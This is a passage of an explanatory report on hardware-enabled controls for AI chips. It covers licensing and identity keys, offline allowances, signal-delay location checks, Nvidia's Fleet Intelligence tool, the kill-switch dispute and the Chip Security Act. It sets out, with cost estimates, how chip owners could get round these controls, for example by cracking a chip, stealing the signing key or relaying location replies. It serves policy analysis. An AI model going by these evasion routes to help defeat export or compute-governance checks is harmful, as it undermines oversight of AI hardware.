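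*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares building these guarantees into new chips with retrofitting them to existing ones. One option is to encrypt the connections between the chips in a cluster. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), argues that the greatest advantage would be in treaties, because countries could make claims about their chips' past and future behaviour that others could check. A treaty could also rely on seals that reveal tampering without preventing it, like those nuclear inspectors use, but inspectors would then have to visit the chips.

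### Three jobs for keys

A chip needs only a public key to check a licence, and all chips can safely share the same one. An attacker must make the chip skip the check or accept a different public key, and repeat this on every chip he wants to use.

A chip needs its own private key and certificate to prove its identity. If all chips of a model shared one key, as in the Siemens controllers, extracting it once would let an attacker impersonate any of them.

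The authority signs licences with a private key, and every chip accepts its signatures. No chip contains this key, so nobody can extract it from one. But someone who steals the key, or calculates it from carelessly made signatures as happened to Sony, can write licences for the whole fleet. Giving each chip its own identity key does not protect against this.

One product does not have to do all of these jobs. A licensing scheme can work without secret keys in the chips, because a serial number and a random number are enough to tie a licence to a chip. Location checks need an identity key in each chip but no licences.

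### One cracked chip

Suppose the owner of a data centre in an approved country has 10,000 chips and cracks one. If he has disabled its licence check, that chip can run without limit, while the other 9,999 still need licences. The authority can stop issuing licences for the cracked chip, but this won't stop it from running because it no longer needs them.

The authority has some influence if the cracked chip depends on uncracked ones. Chips that connect only to neighbours with valid certificates would not connect to a chip whose certificate the manufacturer had revoked. The owner can avoid this by building a cluster entirely out of cracked chips.

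If the owner has extracted the identity key, he can sign false statements in that chip's name, for example that it is switched off or runs only small jobs. He cannot sign for the other chips, because their certificates contain different public keys. There are exceptions, all of which have occurred in other products:

- Some chips may share a key, like the Android phones in a batch.
- The verifier may ask only whether a chip is genuine and not which one it is, as the eSIM servers did.
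- One chip may report on behalf of a group. FlexHEG devices would coordinate to make claims about large jobs spread over many chips. If the cracked chip combined the reports, it could falsify the total unless the verifier also checked each chip's own signature.

A stolen identity key would also defeat location checks based on signal delay. In these checks, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. With the chip's identity key, however, the owner can ship the chip anywhere and leave an ordinary computer near the server to sign the replies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),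 a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, though not near a border.

If nobody has cracked a chip, how long it can work offline depends on how its licence measures time. Suppose the licence allows 90 days of continuous work. If smugglers take the chip at a random moment, it has 45 days of work left on average, so 10,000 chips have about 450,000 chip-days. The allowance runs down only while the chip works, so smugglers can spread it over several years. An expiry date would end the licence on time, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't stop or set back. Thirty-day licences would cut the average to 15 days, but honest owners would have to renew three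 times as often.

### The cost of freeing 10,000 chips

Under the earlier formula, F + c·n, the cost of an attack depends heavily on its type. The example assumes that each chip costs $30,000, so the cluster is worth $300 million, and that finding a working attack costs F = $5 million in every case. The values of c below are also assumptions, chosen to illustrate the range.

| What the attacker does | Per-device cost c | Total for 10,000 chips | Share of the cluster's price |
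|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the licence-signing key | $0 | $5 million | 2% |
| Exploits a flaw through software | $50 | $5.5 million | 2% |
| Disturbs each chip's power supply with a small circuit board | $500 | $10 million | 3% |
| Opens each enclosure, destroying one chip in ten | about $8,900 | $94 million | 31% |
| Disables 5,000 security blocks in each chip, one minute per block | $25,000 | $255 million | 85% |

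In the fourth case, each attempt costs $5,000, and the attacker needs about 11,100 attempts to get 10,000 working chips. The 1,100 chips he destroys account for $33 million of the total. In the last case, a machine that rents for $300 an hour spends 83 hours on each chip. One machine would need about 95 years for the whole cluster, so the attacker would have to find 95 of them to finish within a year.

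The first three attacks add almost nothing to the price of a cluster. A state could also afford the fourth, and even the last costs less than a second cluster. Time and scarce equipment might therefore deter a rich attacker more than money would. Having thousands of security blocks helps only against attacks that disable them one at a time. All the blocks have the same design and accept licences from the same authority, so a flaw in the block or a stolen signing key would disable them all. Nvidia's chips have shared such a flaw before, and segher and Wanda used it to read HDCP keys out of graphics cards.

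*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that lock if they enter an unauthorised area or somebody tampers with them. It states that such features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". They are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, alongside ordinary export controls. By this standard, even a $10 million cost to unlock a cluster helps, because a small smuggler would need the money and expertise before unlocking the first chip.

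### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025, a few days after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its H20 chip, the company published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. He distinguished such controls from phone features like remote wiping, which is software the owner chooses to use. In his view, a manufacturer that built a central control into its hardware would be giving attackers a class break.

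Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government promoted from 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each kept half of it. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. To make this possible, the chip sent a 128-bit field with every call, containing its serial number and the encrypted key for the call. The receiving chip did not work if the field was invalid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, found that this test relied on a check value of only 16 bits. A caller could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the chip's strong encryption without the police being able to decrypt the call.

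The comparison supports only part of Reber's argument. A thief who obtained both agencies' databases could have listened to any Clipper call, which is the kind of central failure he feared. But a licence-signing key would not give anyone access to an owner's data. Blaze's attack let users escape the control but did not let outsiders in, so its lesson for enforcement hardware is that owners will look for an easy way around the check.

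Supporters of licensing answer that it needs no secret access. CNAS argued that on-chip governance could protect users' privacy. In the offline scheme, the authority cannot send commands to a chip, which stops only when its allowance runs out. A thief with the signing key could therefore unlock chips but not shut them down. The authority could still shut chips down by refusing to renew their licences, and a foreign customer might see little difference between that and a kill switch. Honest owners' chips would also stop if the authority lost its key or came under attack.

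*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to agree before a chip may run. Suppose three organisations each hold a signing key and any two can issue a licence, so no single organisation can block a licence that the other two support. If each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its key to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two in a year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The thefts would not be independent if all three organisations used the same software to guard their keys, because a single flaw in it could expose them together.

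Central keys would exist even if no one built licensing into chips. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, and Petrie's proposal relies on a firmware signer being able to add a licence check later. Someone who stole the signing key could write firmware that stops working on a given date, but would still have to get owners to install it.

### What is in use

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool proves a chip's identity and location but does not control whether the chip runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool, which Nvidia presented in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program with read-only access on its servers, and the program sends data from the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptographic attestation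 to confirm that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. On the older Hopper chips, it collects data without this check.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They will use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and that the company would continue to inspect customers' sites. It did not give a start date or explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

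The announcement followed months of argument over whether such tracking was possible. In March, Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the requirement, replied that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this.

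A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without importing anything. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

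### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would oblige the American government to require some protection against smuggling. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said that the text had changed little, though the final version was still unpublished.

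The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version in March by 42 votes to 0. The bill does not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and the Commerce Department can grant exemptions, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a blogger without legal training, quotes the main provisions:

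- Within a year of the law taking effect, exported advanced chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The 2025 version allowed 180 days.
- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic inspections of the customer's site.
- Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering, including attempts to fake a result.
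- The department may require stronger mechanisms later. Rehman calculated that these could take about four years.

An exporter could comply without any cryptography if the department accepted inspections. Rehman argued that inspections should be unannounced, because owners could otherwise move chips before inspectors arrived. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signal-based location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, warned that the bill's mechanisms might miss their security aims and harm American chip makers.

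Even the strictest of these mechanisms would only show where a chip is. Foster wanted more from the beginning, telling Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and also stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip can connect. Such a law would need an authority to issue the licences, and therefore the central signing key that Nvidia and the researchers disagree about.
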